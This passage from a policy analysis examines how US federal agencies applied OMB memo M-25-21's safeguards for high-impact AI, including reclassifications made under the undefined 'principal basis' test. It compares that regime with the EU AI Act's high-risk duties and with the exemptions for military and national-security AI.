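Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the practices in place. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) examined the inventories of AI uses that agencies had published for 2025. It counted 445 high-impact uses among more than 3,600 and found that over 85% of the deployed ones lacked some of the required information about safeguards. The agencies may have had safeguards they didn't write down, but the public could not check.

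For FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done by the deadline. The answers and the updated inventories varied widely:

| Agency | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Labor | Reported full compliance; listed one high-impact use, software that removes personal details |
| Veterans Affairs | Reported full compliance and filled in the safeguards for 90 deployed uses; retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage |
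| NASA | Reported proper guardrails for its one high-impact use, but its inventory listed the monitoring plans as unfinished and the independent review as incomplete |
| State | Retired one high-impact use; gave no information on appeals for its other two |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified one use as not high-impact; had not met every requirement for its one deployed high-impact use |
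| Energy | Reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | Posted no updated inventory and did not respond to FedScoop |

Compliance with these rules mostly means that officials filled in a form. The Small Business Administration reported no high-impact uses, but in September its inspector general concluded that the agency needed better ways to classify them (Bracken, 2026, *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*). Another watchdog found that the IRS inconsistently tracked how it evaluated data-quality checks for its high-impact models (Bracken, 2026, *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*).

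The Department of Homeland Security, which has more than 50 high-impact AI uses at various stages, updated its inventory in July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* reports that the department filled in most of the missing safeguards and reclassified one airport screening tool as high-impact. The department also retired an immigration tool, in use since 2019, that scored people from one to five on how likely they were to abscond.

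Other changes are harder to defend. The border agency lowered the label on an identity tool for travellers without giving a reason, and deleted the safeguards it had listed. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a licence-plate tracking tool back to the pilot stage, where the exemption applies, although the tool had been operational since September 2025. In October, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) concluded in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that the department and ICE had failed to meet even the administration's minimal transparency standards.

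Almost no agency has used a waiver. FedScoop found one at the Department of Energy, which skipped the independent review for a document-search tool at Los Alamos. The inventory lists that tool as not high-impact, which would mean it needed no waiver. Agencies have good reason to prefer finding that a use is not high-impact, because that removes all seven practices and does not expire, while a waiver usually removes one practice and must be renewed every year.

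### When a tool "merely informs" a decision

Most of the disputes over labels stem from the term "principal basis", which the memo does not define. The memo states that a use can be high-impact even with human oversight. But a footnote says that AI can be part of a decision in one of the presumed categories without being a principal basis for it. An agency can therefore easily argue that the safeguards don't apply because an official makes the final decision and the tool only informs it.

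Agencies have used this argument often. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that agencies presumed 110 uses to be high-impact and then determined that they were not. Brookings matched entries from 2024 and 2025 and found 32 uses that had the Biden administration's equivalent labels in the first year but lost them in the second, including software that sorts threats reported to FBI field offices. In more than half of these cases, the agency explained that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Another 175 uses kept a comparable label, and eight gained one.

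The Department of Health and Human Services labelled two of its nearly 450 AI uses high-impact, compared with 59% at Veterans Affairs. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’* describes one use that lost the label. The department receives hundreds of reports a day about the safety of children released from its care. In 2024 it listed a tool that would help with the backlog by recommending which reports to prioritise. A very similar entry for 2025 mentions only extracting facts and checking that forms are complete.

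If the department really dropped the ranking, a lower label is reasonable. But extraction errors can matter too. If the software leaves out a sentence about a bruise, a busy reviewer working from the extracted facts may never open the original report.

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, gives the fullest official reading of "principal basis" in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026). The document applies only to hiring and does not bind OMB. OPM asks what actually supplies the reason for a decision. If an official studies an applicant's documents and reaches an independent conclusion, the AI is generally not a principal basis. If the official approves the AI's recommendation without checking the documents, or just repeats its reasoning, the AI is a principal basis, even if the written procedure says otherwise.

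OPM wants officials who would reach the same result from the source documents alone. This is a much better test than asking who signs the form, but it is hard to apply because it relies on the written record. Someone persuaded by a recommendation can usually find evidence in the file to support it, so nobody can tell from a file written after officials saw the AI's answer whether they would have reached the same result without it. In the false-reliance experiment, physicians abandoned correct answers they had already reached on their own.

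An agency could measure the tool's influence directly by giving the same 100 invented applications to two randomly chosen groups of officials. One group would see a recommendation to reject each applicant, and the other a recommendation to accept. If officials in the first group reject 60 applications on average and those in the second reject 25, the recommendation changed the result in at least 35 of the 100 cases, whatever reasons the officials wrote down.

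Agencies have to test a tool and monitor how much people rely on it only after they have classified its use as high-impact. An agency that decides a tool merely informs its staff therefore doesn't have to collect the evidence that could prove that decision wrong. The correct classification can also change over time. An IT official at the Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts, according to Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*. If reviewers leave and nobody replaces them, a tool that used to inform decisions may start making them while its classification stays the same.

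OPM makes a fair point that some agencies treated every use of AI in hiring as high-impact. A tool that detects a missing signature doesn't need a full impact assessment, and doing one takes time away from reviewing riskier tools. But OPM also exempts some tools that assess and recommend candidates, provided an official checks the documents. In *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (Alder, 2026), Quinn Anex-Ries, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, says such a tool could strongly affect who gets a job and still avoid the safeguards.

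Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, suggested to FedScoop that it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. That test would cover many trivial uses if it applied to every decision, but it would suit decisions in which a mistake could kill someone, because testing a harmless tool does little harm compared with missing a dangerous one. M-25-21 already lists risks that arise even when AI "merely informs" a decision, so OMB could extend the safeguards to these cases without changing its account of where the risks come from.

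Conversational tools cause a further problem because they have no fixed use. One of the two uses that the Department of Energy reclassified was Microsoft's Copilot office assistant. The new label may well be right when Copilot drafts emails, but an employee can also paste in a safety report and ask what to do about it. An inventory of approved uses will not include the uses that employees improvise. By 2025, more than three-quarters of the large agencies had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees, according to an OMB official quoted by FedScoop.

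### How the EU sorts uses

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans a short list of practices, including social scoring and predicting from someone's profile or personality alone that they will commit a crime. The bans mostly concern manipulation, surveillance and discrimination. None of them bans a medical or disaster-planning tool simply because its mistakes could kill many people.

High-risk uses are legal but carry heavy duties. A system can fall into this class in two ways. It may be part of a product that already needs an outside safety check, as most software that recommends medical treatment does under EU device rules. Or its use may appear in a list called Annex III. The entries closest to planning are:

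- classifying emergency calls, dispatching police, fire and ambulance crews or setting their priorities, and triaging emergency patients
- safety components used to run road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity
- deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits and services, including healthcare

Most other uses face few or no duties under the Act, although people must generally be told when they are dealing with a chatbot.

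For high-risk uses, the Act divides the work between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it:

| | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Manage risks, test the system, document it and design it for human oversight | Assign trained people with the authority to oversee it; public bodies also assess its effects on fundamental rights |
| During use | Collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life, under a written plan | Monitor it according to the provider's instructions and keep its logs for at least six months |
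| When something goes wrong | Correct, disable or withdraw it; report serious incidents within 15 days, or sooner for deaths and major infrastructure failures | Suspend use if the system presents a risk; inform the provider and the authorities |

This division should help with rare errors. A dispatch centre may dismiss one strange ranking in a year as chance, but a provider that hears about the same fault from 30 centres will recognise a pattern. The Act also requires providers to design systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias. Like M-25-21, it sets no error limit. It requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and leaves most of the detail to technical standards.

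The Act has its own version of the "principal basis" problem. A use listed in Annex III is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not "materially influencing" the outcome of a decision. The exception covers narrow tasks, such as sorting documents, improving work a person has already finished or preparing for an assessment. It never covers systems that profile people. These limits make it tighter than the American wording, but "preparing for an assessment" could still describe a summary that leaves out an important fact. The provider first judges whether the exception applies and must document that judgment.

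The EU's rules provide for stronger enforcement, but for now only the weaker American safeguards are in force. A company that breaches the EU's high-risk duties can face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whereas M-25-21 gives the public no rights enforceable in court. The EU duties were due to begin applying in August 2026, before the technical standards were ready. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

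### Three tools under both sets of rules

| Tool | M-25-21 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts a local hazard plan | Probably not high-impact; a town's own use is outside the memo | Not in Annex III, so no high-risk duties |
| Ranks emergency calls | Presumed high-impact at a federal dispatch centre; a county's use is outside the memo | High-risk, with duties from December 2027 |
| Helps to choose military targets | Outside, as part of a national security system | Outside, if used only for military purposes |

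Both regimes would impose few requirements on a tool like the one in FEMA's pilot, which is reasonable while planners have months to correct a draft. That could change if FEMA used AI to approve the finished plans. Approval affects which communities can get certain grants, so the tool could become a principal basis for a decision about federal money.

If planners used the drafting tool during a flood to decide which streets to evacuate first, the two regimes would apply different tests. A federal agency would have to determine whether the tool had become a principal basis for a public safety decision. In the EU, the tool's classification would depend on whether the work counted as dispatching emergency services, because Annex III has no general entry for evacuation planning. A fixed list makes it harder for an organisation to argue that the rules don't apply, but it can omit dangerous uses.

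The EU has the clearer rule for ranking emergency calls. It names the use and applies to local dispatch centres as well as national ones. Most American emergency calls go to local centres, which M-25-21 doesn't cover. When 40 calls are waiting, the ranking determines whose call a dispatcher hears first, and nobody can independently review a call they haven't reached. A federal centre might still argue, wrongly, that its dispatchers make the real decisions because they listen to every call.

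### What governs military tools instead

M-25-21 does not apply to AI that is part of a "national security system", a legal category that includes systems for commanding military forces and those that handle classified information. This exclusion depends on the kind of system, not on the stakes. A tool that helps the Army choose bombing targets needs none of the seven practices, even though the memo's list of presumed uses includes attacks that could seriously injure people. An unclassified tool that helps set the pay of civilian Army staff could need all seven. The memo also exempts intelligence agencies from the practices altogether, although OMB encourages these agencies to follow them.

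The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government or a company runs them. If an army lends its planning software to a civilian rescue service, the Act covers that use. Tools for nuclear planning fall outside both regimes for the same reasons as targeting aids.

The laws of war still require attackers to take feasible precautions to verify that a target is military. They apply to the attack itself and don't specify how many test cases software must pass before a commander relies on it. For American systems, OMB also points to the Pentagon's responsible AI strategy, the intelligence agencies' ethics principles and Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons. That directive doesn't clearly cover targeting software such as Maven. The Pentagon's 2026 adoption policy rewards fast release.

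Congress can ask about military uses of AI, usually in private. In October 2026, the senior minority members of two House committees requested a closed-door briefing on the use of AI to inform military operations, covering record-keeping, suppliers' contracts and cybersecurity (Wilkinson, 2026, *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*).

Secrecy is the best argument for the exemptions. If a military published the conditions in which its targeting software fails, an enemy would know how to hide. Some civilian safeguards also make no sense in war, such as appeals, which nobody can offer to the people in a targeted building. These are good reasons to drop appeals and keep test results secret, but they don't justify skipping the tests. A military can test a tool, assess its likely harms, monitor it, train its operators and assign people to oversee it without publishing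 anything, and the analysts who use it can report faults through classified channels. An inspector with the right clearance could then check the records, as inspectors general already do for other secret programmes.
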